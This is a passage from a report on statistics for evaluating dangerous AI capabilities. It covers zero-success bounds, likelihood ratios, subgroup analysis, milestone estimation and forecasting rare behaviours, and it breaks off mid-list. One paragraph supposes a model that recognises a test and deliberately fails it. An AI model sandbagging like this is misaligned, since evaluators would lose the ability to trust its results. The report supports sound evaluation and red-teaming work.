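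The argument for leniency is strong when a significant result means "this model may be more dangerous here" and the response is to run more tests. It doesn't hold when a developer claims that a new model is safer in particular categories, because a false positive is then the dangerous mistake. With 39 uncorrected tests, a developer could usually find a category or two in which the new model looked safer by chance, so strict correction is appropriate for such claims.

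### Small subgroups that overlap

Subgroups shrink quickly when an evaluator combines several characteristics. *A structured regression approach for evaluating model performance across intersectional subgroups* (Herlihy, Truong and colleagues, 2024) gives an example from a dataset of hospital patients with diabetes. Of 5,000 patients, 2,689 are women and 620 are women over 80, but only 6 are Hispanic women over 80. Splitting the patients by race, age and gender produces 32 subgroups, nearly half with fewer than 25 patients. A cyber evaluation split by language, attack type and level of defence would have the same problem.

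The method uses one regression to estimate all the subgroups. The regression has a term for each characteristic, such as being over 80, so the estimate for a small subgroup also uses data from larger ones that share a characteristic with it. It also has a term for each subgroup, since a subgroup can differ from what its characteristics would predict. A penalty on the size of the terms shrinks those that the data support only weakly. With no penalty, each estimate equals the subgroup's own average, and with a very large one, every subgroup gets the same estimate. The method sets the penalty by testing how well the model predicts data left out of the fit.

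The team tested this on an algorithm that selects patients for extra care after they leave hospital. They drew 20 samples of 5,000 from about 74,000 hospital admissions, which served as the truth, and compared the estimates of six performance measures with those from four other methods:

- each subgroup's own average
- an earlier regression method that models the algorithm's risk scores
- the James–Stein estimator, which pulls every average towards a common value
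- empirical Bayes, a form of partial pooling

Structured regression, James–Stein and empirical Bayes were all much more accurate than the first two, especially in subgroups of 25 or fewer. The three performed similarly, though structured regression tended to do best in small subgroups and empirical Bayes was slightly ahead in large ones. Most of the gain therefore seems to come from sharing information at all, and less from the choice of method. The main practical advantage of structured regression is that it comes with a way to calculate confidence intervals, which were up to 20% narrower than intervals from separate averages and still had about the right coverage.

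Herlihy and colleagues also used data on five commercial speech-recognition systems, which made more errors for Black speakers and for men. They tested for an interaction, meaning whether the error rate for Black men was higher than the separate effects of race and gender would predict. When they treated all 4,282 recordings as independent, the interaction was significant, with a p-value below 0.1%. But the recordings came from only 105 people. When they averaged each person's recordings before testing, the separate effects remained significant but the interaction did not.

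The interaction test can also give a wrong result when its model fits the data poorly. In one of the team's artificial datasets, outcomes depended only on how many diagnoses patients had, but the test for an interaction between age and race still gave a p-value below 0.1%.

Neither dataset involved a language model, and the team says the method needs further validation in new domains. HiBayES, AISI's software for multilevel models, applies a similar idea to language models.

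### When two deployments handle different cases

A company might compare the failure rates of one model in two deployments. Those rates can differ even if the model behaves identically in both. Suppose it fails on 1% of routine requests and 10% of hard ones wherever it runs:

| Deployment | Routine requests | Hard requests | Overall failure rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 90% | 10% | 0.9 × 1% + 0.1 × 10% = 1.9% |
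| B | 50% | 50% | 0.5 × 1% + 0.5 × 10% = 5.5% |

B looks almost three times as unreliable as A, although the only difference between them is the mix of cases. With 1,000 requests each, A would have about 19 failures and B about 55, which gives a p-value below 0.01%, and more data would make the gap look even more certain.

The mix of requests can also reverse a comparison. If better safeguards cut B's failure rates to 0.5% on routine requests and 8% on hard ones, B would be safer than A on both kinds. Its overall failure rate would still be 4.25%, more than twice A's.

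Standardisation removes this effect by applying the same mix to both deployments:

standardised rate = sum over case types of (share in the chosen mix × failure rate for that type)

With a mix of half routine and half hard requests, both deployments in the table have a standardised rate of 5.5%. With A's mix, both have 1.9%. Either mix correctly shows that the model is equally reliable in both deployments.

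The correction makes the estimate less precise when one type of case is rare. Only 100 of A's 1,000 requests are hard, but they count for half of the result in the half-and-half mix, so the standard error of A's rate rises from 0.4 to 1.5 percentage points. If A had received no hard requests, calculating its standardised rate would require guessing how the model would have handled them.

The choice of mix matters when the deployments differ by more in one type of case than in another. Suppose a third deployment, C, fails on 2% of routine requests and 6% of hard ones. C's overall failure rate is 2.4% with A's mix, which is worse than A's 1.9%, but 4.0% with the half-and-half mix, which is better than A's 5.5%. Which deployment is safer depends on the mix, so the evaluator should report the rates for each type of case and choose a mix that resembles the planned use.

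Standardisation also requires both deployments to sort their cases in the same way. *Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems* (Rao, Keller and colleagues, 2026) collects views on monitoring from three NIST workshops and 87 papers. One participant complained that metrics are calculated differently across uses of AI, which makes it hard to build shared monitoring tools. The paper also cites a warning that developers, hosts and providers each have only partial information about a deployed system. If one company's "hard" requests are harder than another's, or if neither records difficulty, a gap caused by the mix of cases will remain after the adjustment.

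### Subgroups chosen before and after seeing the results

A p-value is valid only if the evaluator would have run the same test whatever the data had looked like. Someone who tries 20 independent ways of splitting the results has a 64% chance of finding at least one difference that is significant at the 5% level when none exists. If they report only that split, readers can't correct for the other 19. Data Colada parodies the practice with a researcher who gets a p-value of 14%, splits the participants by their fathers' age, and then gets 4.8%.

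A pattern can also mislead when the categories were fixed in advance, if the evaluator decides afterwards which ones to emphasise. Del Pinal and colleagues singled out misinformation and cybercrime as the subordinate model's weak points, based on the Mistral results. In the larger Qwen models, the subordinate model's harm rate for misinformation was again higher than the virtuous model's, but by 14 points instead of 37. For cybercrime, its harm rate was lower, at 17% compared with 20% for the virtuous model. The base model and the training also changed, so this isn't an exact repeat of the experiment, but it suggests that the weakness on misinformation is more general than the one on cybercrime.

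The usual protection is to write down the subgroups, the measure and the correction before the test. Publishing the plan could reveal sensitive details of a dangerous-capability evaluation. Vaccaro and colleagues therefore propose that national AI safety institutes register plans confidentially and have independent reviewers check the methods before data collection begins.

An evaluator shouldn't ignore a difference just because nobody planned to look for it, since a jump in success at one type of attack may be the first sign of a new skill. The evaluator should report that they found the difference after seeing the results, say how many subgroups they examined, and test it on new tasks of the same type. Repeating the original tasks isn't enough, because the evaluator picked out the subgroup for its results on those tasks.

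## What does a record of zero successes prove?

An AI system that fails every attempt at a dangerous task may be unable to do it, or may succeed too rarely for a short test to show. A record of zero successes can't distinguish between these possibilities, but it puts an upper limit on the success rate. After ten attempts with no successes, that limit is about 26% at 95% confidence. Even after several hundred failures, the risk can be large once many people are using the system.

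### The exact upper bound and the rule of three

If the true success rate is *p* and attempts are independent, the probability that all *n* attempts fail is (1 − *p*)^*n*. For ten attempts, this is 35% at a true rate of 10%, 11% at a rate of 20% and 3% at a rate of 30%. The upper bound is the rate at which the probability falls to exactly 5%:

upper bound = 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*)

After ten failures in ten attempts, the one-sided 95% upper bound on the success rate is 25.9%. A one-sided bound makes sense because the lower limit is zero. The two-sided 95% Clopper–Pearson interval has an upper limit of 31%, so a report should say which bound it uses.

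Solving the same equation for *n* gives *n* = ln(0.05)/ln(1 − *p*), the number of failures, with no successes, needed to bound the rate at *p*. A bound of 1% takes 299 failures, and a bound of 0.1% takes about 3,000.

The natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3, and ln(1 − *p*) is close to −*p* when *p* is small, so the upper bound is roughly 3/*n*. Hanley and Lippman-Hand published this "rule of three" for doctors in 1983, in *If Nothing Goes Wrong, Is Everything All Right?* In *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* (1995), Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues urged surgeons to remember the rule when they read that an operation has had no complications. They give the rule for samples of more than 30 patients. When *n* is 10, it gives 30%, which is too high. Browne, in *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems Comments and Replies*, suggests 3/(*n* + 1.7), which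 gives 25.6%.

Bayesian bounds depend on the prior, even when the analyst tries to choose a neutral one. After ten failures, the success rate has a 95% probability of being below 24% with the uniform prior and below 17% with the Jeffreys prior. *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems* gives this kind of difference as one reason to use a prior based on real information.

### Two systems that both score zero

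Two systems that each fail all ten attempts can have very different success rates. Suppose one succeeds 10% of the time and the other 0.01% of the time. Both would score zero in 35% of such experiments, although the first is a thousand times more likely to succeed on each attempt. When both score zero out of ten, the Newcombe interval for the difference in their success rates runs from −28 to 28 percentage points.

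Each system would need about 381 failures, with no successes, to show that the two success rates are within one percentage point of each other. Even then, one rate could be many times the other, because either could be arbitrarily close to zero.

A record of zero successes also makes it hard to tell whether a later system has improved. The earlier checkpoint of Claude Mythos Preview that AISI tested never finished the cyber range Cooling Tower, and the newer one finished it in 3 of 10 attempts. If the earlier checkpoint also had ten attempts, Fisher's exact test would give a p-value of 21% for the difference. The newer checkpoint may well be better, but these attempts alone would be weak evidence of that.

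### From one attempt to a whole deployment

A system with a low success rate per attempt, *p*, can still be likely to succeed at least once, because it may get thousands of attempts once deployed. The chance of at least one success in *B* independent attempts is pass@*B*, or 1 − (1 − *p*)^*B*.

Substituting the upper bound for *p* gives 1 − 0.05^(*B*/*n*), which depends only on the ratio of the deployment's size to the test's. If the two are the same size, the result is 95%.

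In AISI's later evaluation of unsanctioned attacks, Anthropic's Opus 5.5 attacked no out-of-scope targets in 300 runs, which puts the upper bound on its attack rate at 1%. The table shows the chance of at least one attack if a company gave the model more tasks of the same kind.

| Further tasks | If the rate is at the upper bound | Averaged over a uniform prior |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 3% | 1% |
| 30 | 26% | 9% |
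| 300 | 95% | 50% |
| 3,000 | Almost 100% | 91% |

The last column uses the formula *B*/(*n* + *B* + 1). Its values are lower because they average over all the rates that the 300 runs allow, including those very close to zero. But neither column supports a claim that 3,000 tasks would be safe. To keep the worst-case chance of an attack below 5%, the test would need about 58 times as many runs as the deployment, all without an attack.

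Real attempts are seldom independent. If a model can attack only some networks, the chance is lower than the formula gives. Attackers can raise it by learning from their failures and choosing the weakest targets, which a test with a fixed procedure wouldn't capture.

Upper bounds also become far too pessimistic when an evaluator adds or multiplies them. Suppose a system fails ten attempts at each of ten kinds of attack. Adding the ten bounds of 26% implies up to 2.6 successes, on average, from one more attempt at each kind. But if every rate were 26%, the chance of 100 failures would be about one in ten trillion. Treating the 100 failures as a single record bounds the average rate at 3%, or 0.3 expected successes. *Estimating Risk when Zero Events have been Observed* warns about this compounding and about comparing two options using the rule of three for one and a different method for the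 other. An evaluator who compares a 26% bound for a system with no successes to an observed rate of 10% for another system could wrongly rank the first as more dangerous.

### How far should the failures change someone's mind?

The upper bound shows which success rates are compatible with the failures. An evaluator deciding whether to release a model may also want to know how much less likely danger is than before the test. Kaur calculates this by comparing a dangerous rate, *d*, with a safer rate, *s*. The odds that the model is dangerous are multiplied by the likelihood ratio:

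likelihood ratio after *n* failures = ((1 − *d*)/(1 − *s*))^*n*

A ratio near 1 means the test has hardly changed the odds. Kaur's main example, in which a "success" is a harmful response, has 520 prompts, the size of the AdvBench suite, and a safer rate that is half the dangerous one. The last column assumes a 50% chance before the test that the model is dangerous.

| Dangerous rate | Safer rate | Likelihood ratio | Chance of danger after the test |
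|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.5% | 0.07 | 6.8% |
| 0.1% | 0.05% | 0.77 | 43.5% |
| 0.01% | 0.005% | 0.97 | 49.3% |

The same 520 harmless responses are strong evidence in the first row and very weak evidence in the last, because a model with a 0.01% rate would probably have passed anyway. Kaur uses the term "evidential ceiling" for the largest shift that one result can produce within a testing budget. No result from *n* attempts favours safety more than *n* failures, so the likelihood ratio above is the ceiling on evidence for safety, and reanalysing the same results can't raise it.

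To multiply the odds by a chosen factor τ, such as 0.1 for a tenfold reduction, the evaluator needs at least this many failures:

*n* = ln(τ)/ln((1 − *d*)/(1 − *s*)), or roughly −ln(τ)/(*d* − *s*)

| Dangerous rate | Odds cut by 2 | Odds cut by 10 | Odds cut by 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 138 | 458 | 915 |
| 0.1% | 1,386 | 4,602 | 9,204 |
| 0.01% | 13,862 | 46,049 | 92,097 |
| 0.001% | 138,629 | 460,514 | 921,028 |

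If evaluators can run at most 100,000 attempts, a record of zero successes can't halve the odds that a system is dangerous when the dangerous rate is below about 0.0014%. For such rare capabilities, Kaur argues that evaluators should stop asking for bigger benchmarks and look for other kinds of evidence. She doesn't claim that any particular weapons-related capability is in this range, since nobody has measured the rates well.

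The required factor depends on how bad each of the two possible mistakes would be. If releasing a dangerous model would be 100 times as bad as an unnecessary delay, and the odds that the model is dangerous start out even, release makes sense only once the test has cut those odds by a factor of 100. At a dangerous rate of 1%, that takes 915 failures.

The number of attempts needed also depends on the safer rate, *s*. Kaur sets it at half the dangerous rate because developers often claim improvements of that size. In a capability test, the alternative may be that the system can't do the task at all. Setting *s* to zero roughly doubles the evidence from each failure, so with a dangerous rate of 1%, a tenfold cut takes 230 attempts instead of 458.

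### One success against none

A single harmful response can be stronger or weaker evidence than a clean result. With one success in *n* attempts, the likelihood ratio is:

(*d*/*s*) × ((1 − *d*)/(1 − *s*))^(*n* − 1)

With *n* = 520 prompts, a dangerous rate *d* of 0.1% and a safe rate *s* of 0.05%, exactly one harmful response multiplies the odds of danger by 1.54, and none divides them by 1.30. One harmful response is therefore the stronger evidence here, but a clean result is stronger once the dangerous rate exceeds about ln(*d*/*s*)/(2*n*(1 − *s*/*d*)), which is 0.13% when *d* is twice *s*.

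Kaur uses the upper range to defend benchmarks, noting that at a 1% rate the clean result carries 1.4 times as much evidence as one harmful response. But at that rate both results favour the safer model, because a model with a 1% rate would give about five harmful responses to 520 prompts, and one is fewer than expected. One harmful response is evidence of danger only when the dangerous rate is below about 0.27%. It is therefore evidence of danger, but weaker evidence than a clean result, only in the narrow range from 0.13% to 0.27%.

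These comparisons apply only when the question is which of two rates is right. If the question is whether a system can do something at all, one genuine, reproduced success is enough to show that it can, but failures can't rule it out, however many there are.

### More discriminating elicitation

Kaur also applies the formula to a skilled red team, a group that attacks a system to find its weaknesses. She replaces *d* and *s* with the probabilities that the team's procedure brings out the harmful behaviour in a dangerous model and in a safe one. If these are 90% and 10%, a single campaign that fails to bring out the behaviour divides the odds that the model is dangerous by nine. A test like the 520-prompt one would need about 4,400 prompts to do the same if *d* were 0.1% and *s* were 0.05%.

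A high attack success rate doesn't by itself make failure strong evidence that a model is safe. If the procedure triggers a harmful response from 90% of dangerous models and 85% of safe ones, five failed campaigns divide the odds that a model is dangerous by less than eight, which is weaker evidence than one failed campaign by the better team. If both figures are 90%, a failed campaign doesn't change the odds.

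Estimating the first probability requires a positive control, a model that is known to have the capability. Kaur finds that almost no laboratory reports how often its procedure succeeds on one. A few trials on a control would still leave plenty of doubt. If the team succeeds in five campaigns out of five, the one-sided 95% lower bound on its success rate is only 55%. At that bound, and with a 10% success rate on safe models, a failed campaign would divide the odds by two rather than nine.

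### Independent attempts and a fixed scoring rule

Kaur's calculations assume independent attempts, but benchmark prompts often come in families written from one template. Suppose the 520 prompts form families of ten, with a correlation of 0.1 between responses in the same family. A beta-binomial model, which accounts for this correlation, raises the upper bound after 520 failures from 0.57% to 0.82%. In a red-team campaign, each probe builds on the last, so a hundred probes count as one attempt.

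Some reports omit the information readers need to make this correction. Kaur cites Anthropic's model card for Claude 2, which states that four of 328 prompts produced a response worse than a standard refusal. The company sampled five responses per prompt, or 1,640 in total, but didn't publish how many of those were harmful. The rate per response, which matters more to users, is therefore unknown.

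Dependence between attempts is more serious if a model recognises the test and deliberately fails, because all its failures then follow from one decision. Suppose a dangerous model has a 10% chance of behaving this way. The probability that it fails every attempt is then at least 10%, however many attempts there are, so no number of failures can cut the odds that the model is dangerous by more than a factor of ten.

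The calculations also assume a fixed scoring rule. A stricter judge that also flags borderline responses will record a higher rate, so a feasible test may be large enough to measure a rare category. The recorded failures then bound the rate of flagged responses, including borderline ones. If a judge instead misses half of the successes, 299 recorded failures bound the true success rate at 2%, not 1%.

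Finally, the bound applies only to tasks like those in the test. Kaur found that prompts in two benchmarks were more than three times as similar to each other as to a sample of ordinary user requests. She notes that this doesn't show how closely the prompts resemble real attacks, and she knows of no large public collection of real attacks.

### Aircraft software and self-driving cars

Engineers faced the same problem decades ago with systems that must almost never fail. Their rare event is a failure instead of a success, but the calculation is the same.

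The usual requirement for critical systems on civil aircraft is fewer than one catastrophic failure per billion hours. According to Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, even this rate gives a fleet of 1,000 aircraft about a 10% chance of at least one such failure over 30 years. They show that testing can't come close to confirming it. If a program has run for *t*₀ hours without failing, and every failure rate seemed equally likely beforehand, then:

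chance of running another *t* hours without failure = *t*₀/(*t*₀ + *t*)

A program that has run for some time without failure has a 50% chance of running that long again without failure. After 1,000 hours without failure, its chance of lasting a million more is 0.1%. A 50% chance of lasting a billion more hours would require a billion hours of testing without failure, which is about 114,000 years on one machine.

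*Driving to Safety*, a 2016 RAND report by Kalra and Paddock, applied the exact zero-event bound to autonomous cars. American drivers had 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles. To show with 95% confidence that they do no worse, autonomous cars would have to drive 275 million miles without a death, which would take 100 cars 12.5 years of driving day and night at 25 miles per hour. Estimating their death rate to within 20% would take 8.8 billion miles, or about 400 years for the same fleet.

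Google's cars had driven about 1.3 million autonomous miles by then without a fatal crash. By the rule of three, that record was compatible with a death rate more than 200 times that of human drivers.

Littlewood and Strigini (2011), revisiting their argument in *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*, accepted that faster computers had made very long simulated tests feasible. How much these tests can show depends on whether the simulation and the program that judges the results are trustworthy. They also denied that their work had set a fixed numerical limit, since what testers can show varies with the system and the evidence available.

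### What prior evidence can and cannot add

Other evidence can reduce the amount of testing needed, but only if it is strong. In one of Littlewood and Strigini's examples, an observer wants to conclude after 1,000 hours of testing that a program has a 50% chance of lasting a million hours. The observer must have put that chance at 46% before the test, so the 1,000 hours add four percentage points.

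Conservative Bayesian inference is a way to use prior evidence without claiming to know more than one does. An assessor rarely has grounds for a complete prior, but may be able to justify one statement, such as "I am 90% sure that the failure rate meets our design goal." Zhao, Salako and colleagues (2020), in *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing*, consider every prior that fits such a statement and use the one that gives the least confidence in safety. Let θ be the prior probability that the rate is no higher than the goal *g*, and let *p* be the higher bound that the assessor wants to prove. With no failures in *n* trials, the worst case puts probability θ exactly on *g* and the rest just above *p*, which gives:

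odds that the rate is below *p* = θ/(1 − θ) × ((1 − *g*)/(1 − *p*))^*n*

The last term is the reciprocal of Kaur's likelihood ratio. If the goal is for cars to be 100 times safer than human drivers, an assessor who is initially 90% sure that they meet it needs 69 million miles without a death to become 95% sure that they are at least as safe as human drivers. An assessor who is initially 10% sure needs 476 million miles, well above RAND's 275 million.

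The method also suits a small AI test. Suppose an evaluator is 90% sure that a model's success rate on a cyber range is at most 0.1%, and the model then fails ten attempts. The evaluator's confidence that the rate is below 10% rises from 90% to 96%. Confidence that it is below 1% rises only to 90.8%, so almost all the support for that claim comes from the prior. No number of failures could justify a bound below 0.1%, because the prior statement gives no reason to prefer any lower rate.

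A developer's good record is a weak source for such a prior. Littlewood and Strigini calculate that if a development method has succeeded in all *k* previous projects, and nothing else is known, the chance that it succeeds in the next is (*k* + 1)/(*k* + 2). Five safe models in a row would justify 86% confidence that the sixth is safe, and reaching 90% would take eight safe models. The calculation assumes that the new model is comparable to the old ones.

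Carrying a test record over to an updated system can also require more testing. In Zhao and colleagues' example, the old version of a car has driven the required 69 million miles without a death. If the assessor is certain that the new version is no worse, the new version needs no further testing. At 99% certainty it needs another 19 million miles, and at 80% about 170 million. The 170 million figure is higher than the old version's requirement because the assessor's 90% confidence in the design goal applied only to the old version. An AI developer who reuses a predecessor's zero-success record relies on the same kind of certainty about the new system.

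A longer clean record can also lower confidence in a system. Salako and Zhao (2022), in *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests*, allow for test results that depend on each other. They find that if an assessor starts with too little confidence, continued good results can eventually lower that confidence, and that in some cases a record with a few failures is more reassuring than a perfect one. A perfect record could come from a reliable system or from tests so similar that they amount to a single test.

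Detailed logs help separate such explanations. Salako and Muhammad (2026), in *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software*, show that counting a vehicle's errors without recording their types can produce dangerously optimistic conclusions, even when the assessor tries to use the counts cautiously. In a cyber test, ten failures could be ten refusals, ten broken tool connections or ten serious attacks that stalled. An evaluator who records only "0 of 10" can't tell which failures a better prompt or a repaired tool would turn into successes.

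## Can a rare success be estimated before it is seen?

After ten failures in ten attempts, a system's success rate could still be as high as 26%. Thousands more attempts would bring that limit down, but one attempt on a cyber range can take a day or more. Researchers have therefore looked for ways to estimate the success rate before anyone has seen a success. Some methods measure how the system does on each part of the task, some extrapolate from the riskiest cases seen so far, and others study an altered system that succeeds more often. All of them rely on an assumption in place of the missing successes. When researchers checked the estimates against real success rates, some were wrong by a factor of ten or more.

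### Splitting a task into milestones

Phuong, Aitchison and colleagues (2024), at Google DeepMind, introduced the milestone method in *Evaluating Frontier Models for Dangerous Capabilities*. Milestones are intermediate steps that the system must pass in a fixed order to complete a long task. The evaluator starts the system at the beginning and counts how often it passes the first milestone. Next, the evaluator starts it from a state in which the first milestone is already complete, counts how often it passes the second, and so on to the end. The estimate is the product of these rates:

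success rate = *p*₁ × *p*₂ × … × *p*ₖ

Here *p*ᵢ is the probability of passing milestone *i* after passing all the earlier ones. The prepared starting state can come from a human-written solution or from one of the system's own runs that got that far.

Suppose a task has three milestones and the system passes each 10% of the time, so it completes the whole task 0.1% of the time. A hundred full attempts would probably produce no successes at all. A hundred attempts at each milestone would produce about ten successes at each, which is enough for a rough estimate of every rate. The gain in precision follows from the relative variance, which is the variance divided by the square of the true rate. With *N* attempts per milestone, it is approximately:

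relative variance = (1/*N*) × sum over milestones of (1 − *p*ᵢ)/*p*ᵢ

Each milestone contributes 0.9/0.1, or 9, so the sum is 27. Dividing by 100 gives a relative variance of 0.27 and a standard error of about 52% of the true rate. For full attempts, the same formula has a single term, 0.999/0.001, which gives a standard error of 316% of the true rate.

This comparison slightly favours the milestone method, because most full attempts fail at the first milestone and could stop there. If full attempts ended at their first failure, about 270 of them would take the same effort as 300 milestone attempts. The standard error of the resulting estimate would still be about 190% of the true rate, and there would be a 76% chance of seeing no success.

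The method can also produce very low upper limits from a small test. *Clean Sheets and Checkpoints* (Yanambaka Venkata, McBride and colleagues, 2026) describes a four-milestone task from the DeepMind study, on which two Gemini 1.0 models failed all ten attempts at every milestone. Using a uniform prior for each milestone, Phuong's team reported a 97.5% upper limit of less than 1 in 2,700 for the success rate of a complete attempt. With a uniform prior for the whole task, forty failures at it would have given a limit of 8.6%. The difference comes from assuming that the model must get past four separate obstacles, each of which it has failed ten times.

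### When an expert picks the next action

If a system can't pass a milestone at all, Phuong and colleagues fall back on a method called expert best-of-*N*. Each time the system has to act, it generates *N* possible actions, and the evaluator sorts them from most to least probable according to the model itself. A human expert goes down the list and picks the first action that seems to make progress. If the expert picks the action in position *i*, the estimated success rate is multiplied by:

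1/(*i*(*i* + 1))

The first position gives a factor of 1/2, the second 1/6 and the third 1/12. If an expert guides a system through five steps and picks positions 1, 1, 2, 1 and 3, the estimated success rate is 1/2 × 1/2 × 1/6 × 1/2 × 1/12, or 1 in 576.

The expert makes success more common than it would be for the system alone, and the factors are meant to correct for this. Højmark, Pimpale and colleagues (2024) point out in *Analyzing Probabilistic Methods for Evaluating Agent Capabilities* that this is a form of importance sampling, a standard technique in which the correct factor is the probability that the system would have taken the action by itself, divided by the probability that it is taken with the expert's help. At a step where nearly every action would work, that ratio is close to 1. But expert best-of-*N* never uses a factor above 1/2, so a system that can't fail on a ten-step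 task would get an estimate of at most 1 in 1,024.

These estimates can't be converted into real success rates, because an easy task and a hard one can get the same estimate. Højmark and colleagues imagine adding trivial steps, such as printing a short message, to the end of an easy task. Each extra step at least halves the estimate but hardly changes the real success rate, so with enough of them the easy task's estimate matches that of a hard one.

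### Both methods on ten tasks

Højmark and colleagues tested the two methods on ten tasks that GPT-3.5 or GPT-4o could complete often enough for their success rate to be measured directly. The tasks involved running code, handling files and solving puzzles, and the team chose ones whose steps depend on each other, which favours the milestone method. They ran 100 full attempts per task and 100 attempts per milestone. For expert best-of-*N* they used only three runs per task, with 16 possible actions at each step. The first column of results counts a run as a success if its final answer was correct.

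| Task | Full attempts | Milestone estimate (upper limit) | Expert best-of-*N* |
|---|---|---|---|
| Edit and rerun a program | 3% | 0.1% (0.3%) | 0.8% |
| Debug a program | 40% | 36% (45%) | 5.0% |
| Marathon arithmetic | 25% | 18% (23%) | Below 0.1% |
| Collatz number sequence | 76% | 67% (75%) | 13.8% |
| Gift exchange puzzle | 48% | 32% (40%) | 1.7% |
| Scavenger hunt through folders | 79% | 39% (48%) | 0.4% |
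| Food sales data | 95% | 77% (84%) | 5.5% |
| Fibonacci numbers | 29% | 25% (33%) | 1.7% |
| Freon volumes | 91% | 56% (65%) | 0.2% |
| Repeated doubling | 96% | 95% (97%) | 0.4% |

All ten milestone estimates were too low, by 14 percentage points on average, and in seven tasks the observed solve rate was above the method's upper limit. The evidence is weaker for three of the seven, the marathon, Collatz and gift exchange tasks, because the Wilson interval for the 100 full attempts includes that limit. The other four misses are too large to explain by uncertainty in the observed solve rate. The most worrying miss was on the program-editing task, where success was rarest and the estimate was about 30 times too low.

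The main cause is the fixed order of milestones. When the team counted a full attempt as a success only if it had submitted every milestone correctly and in order, nine of the ten rates fell within the milestone method's intervals. The exception was again the program-editing task, where one attempt in 100 succeeded and the interval's upper limit was 0.3%. Even this mismatch may be chance, since a true rate of 0.3% would produce at least one success in 100 attempts 26% of the time. The method therefore seems to estimate the success rate along the planned route well, but it misses successes by other routes. In the scavenger hunt, 79 runs found the right answer, but only 46 of them passed every milestone in order.

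This bias probably matters more for capable systems and realistic tasks. AISI's range Zero Energy has no planted route of attack, so nobody could list its milestones in advance with much confidence. Small errors in the estimate for each step also compound over a long task. If a system passed each of the 32 steps on The Last Ones 98% of the time, it would finish 52% of its attempts, but an evaluator who estimated 96% for each step would predict 27%.

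Expert best-of-*N* did much worse. Its estimates were too low for every task and had little relation to the real solve rates. GPT-3.5 completed the doubling task 96% of the time, but the method estimated 0.4%. The task has eight milestones, and eight first-place picks would give 1 in 256, which is also about 0.4%, so the estimate may reflect little more than the number of steps. The estimates were far too low even though the average left out failed runs, which should have raised them.

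### Whether a failure erases progress

Both methods estimate the chance that one full attempt succeeds. An attacker can usually try many times, so the risk depends heavily on what happens after a failure. Yanambaka Venkata and colleagues calculate this risk for a record with no successes, which they call a clean sheet. Their example has four milestones with ten failures each, like the Gemini record. They ask how many tries a system could have before its chance of completing the task might exceed 1%, counting each try at a single milestone separately.

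The answer depends on how high the success rates could be. If all four milestones have the same rate *p*, the exact upper bound on *p* after 40 failures is 8.8% at 97.5% confidence.

If every failure sends the system back to the start, it needs four successes in a row to complete the task. With *B* tries in total, such a run could start at any of the first *B* − 3. The probability of four successes from any given start is *p*⁴, or 0.006%, where *p* is the chance of success on a single try. The chance of completing the task is therefore at most (*B* − 3) × *p*⁴, which stays just under 1% for up to 169 tries. A computer-assisted proof extends this to 185 tries.

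If the system keeps its progress after a failure, its four successes need not be in a row. At a rate of 8.8%, the chance of at least four successes is 0.8% in 10 tries and 1.2% in 11, so the same record supports a risk below 1% for only 10 tries. With 169 tries, a system with these rates would be almost certain to finish. Supporting a risk below 1% for that many tries would take about 750 recorded failures, or nearly 190 at each milestone.

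If a task has *k* milestones and each of *B* tries has a chance *p* of passing the next one, the chance of completion, when it is small, is about *Bp*^*k* if failures erase all progress and (*Bp*)^*k*/*k*! if they erase none. With four milestones, doubling the number of tries doubles the chance of completion in the first case and multiplies it by 16 in the second. Real tasks often fall between these cases because checkpoints save progress at some milestones.

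An evaluator should therefore find out which case applies before quoting a limit. The Last Ones has no defenders to remove an attacker, so a failed step mostly uses up tokens and the system keeps the access it has gained. This is closer to the 10-try case. A company that detects intruders and resets stolen passwords would be closer to the 169-try case, at least for attacks it notices.

Both limits also depend on what the paper calls the transport assumption, which is that the success rates measured from prepared states are at least as high as the rates the system would have in deployment, whatever has happened earlier in the attack. The test doesn't check this assumption, which could fail if a prepared state lacks notes that the system would have written for itself, or hides a shortcut that it would have found on the way. The calculation also assumes that the system can't skip a milestone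 or take another route, and this assumption failed in the test of ten tasks.

A shared cause can break the assumption that steps succeed independently, even if every measured rate is correct. Suppose one campaign in ten faces a network with a flaw that lets both steps of a two-step attack succeed, and in the other nine neither step is possible. Testing each step separately, on a new network every time, would give a success rate of 10% for each. Multiplying these rates gives 1%, but the system completes the attack in 10% of campaigns.

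### Splitting without a fixed route

Højmark and colleagues suggested that evaluators borrow weighted ensemble sampling, a method from physics that also divides a rare event into stages but doesn't require a fixed route. Liu, Didier and colleagues have since adapted it to text in *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models* (2026). Their version starts many outputs at once and pauses them at intervals. At each pause, it copies partial outputs that look likely to lead to the rare event, drops some of the others, and adjusts each output's weight so that the copying and dropping don't distort the estimate.

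Suppose a model starts 100 outputs, each with a weight of 1%. At the first pause, four look promising. The method continues 50 copies drawn from those four and 50 drawn from the other 96. The promising group still has a total weight of 4%, so each of its 50 copies now has a weight of 0.08%. If five of these copies and none of the others end in the rare event, the estimate is 5 × 0.08%, or 0.4%. An ordinary test with 100 outputs can't give any estimate between 0% and 1%.

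Liu and colleagues prove that the estimate is correct on average no matter how the method sorts the partial outputs. Poor sorting only makes the estimate noisier, but a poorly chosen milestone biases it. They report that the method was more efficient and reliable than ordinary sampling on several safety-related tasks.

The method's estimates are correct on average, but a single test can still end with no successes and an estimate of zero. The method also requires the evaluator to copy a half-finished attempt. That is easy for text, but for a cyber range it would mean saving and duplicating the whole network along with the model's memory of the attack.

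### Forecasting from the highest-risk queries

Weighted ensemble sampling concerns a single prompt. A deployed model receives millions of different prompts, and the danger may come from a few that are unusually likely to cause harm. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025) uses a small set of prompts to predict how bad the worst one in a much larger set will be. It measures each prompt's elicitation probability, the probability that one response shows the behaviour of interest. A prompt that a model refuses nearly every time may still have an elicitation probability of one in a million.

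The team then extrapolates from the highest probabilities using extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that studies maximums and other extremes. Under fairly general conditions, the upper tail of a distribution takes one of three standard shapes, and the team assumes one of these, the Gumbel. The forecast works like this:

1. Convert each elicitation probability *p* to a score, ψ = −ln(−ln *p*), which rises as *p* rises.
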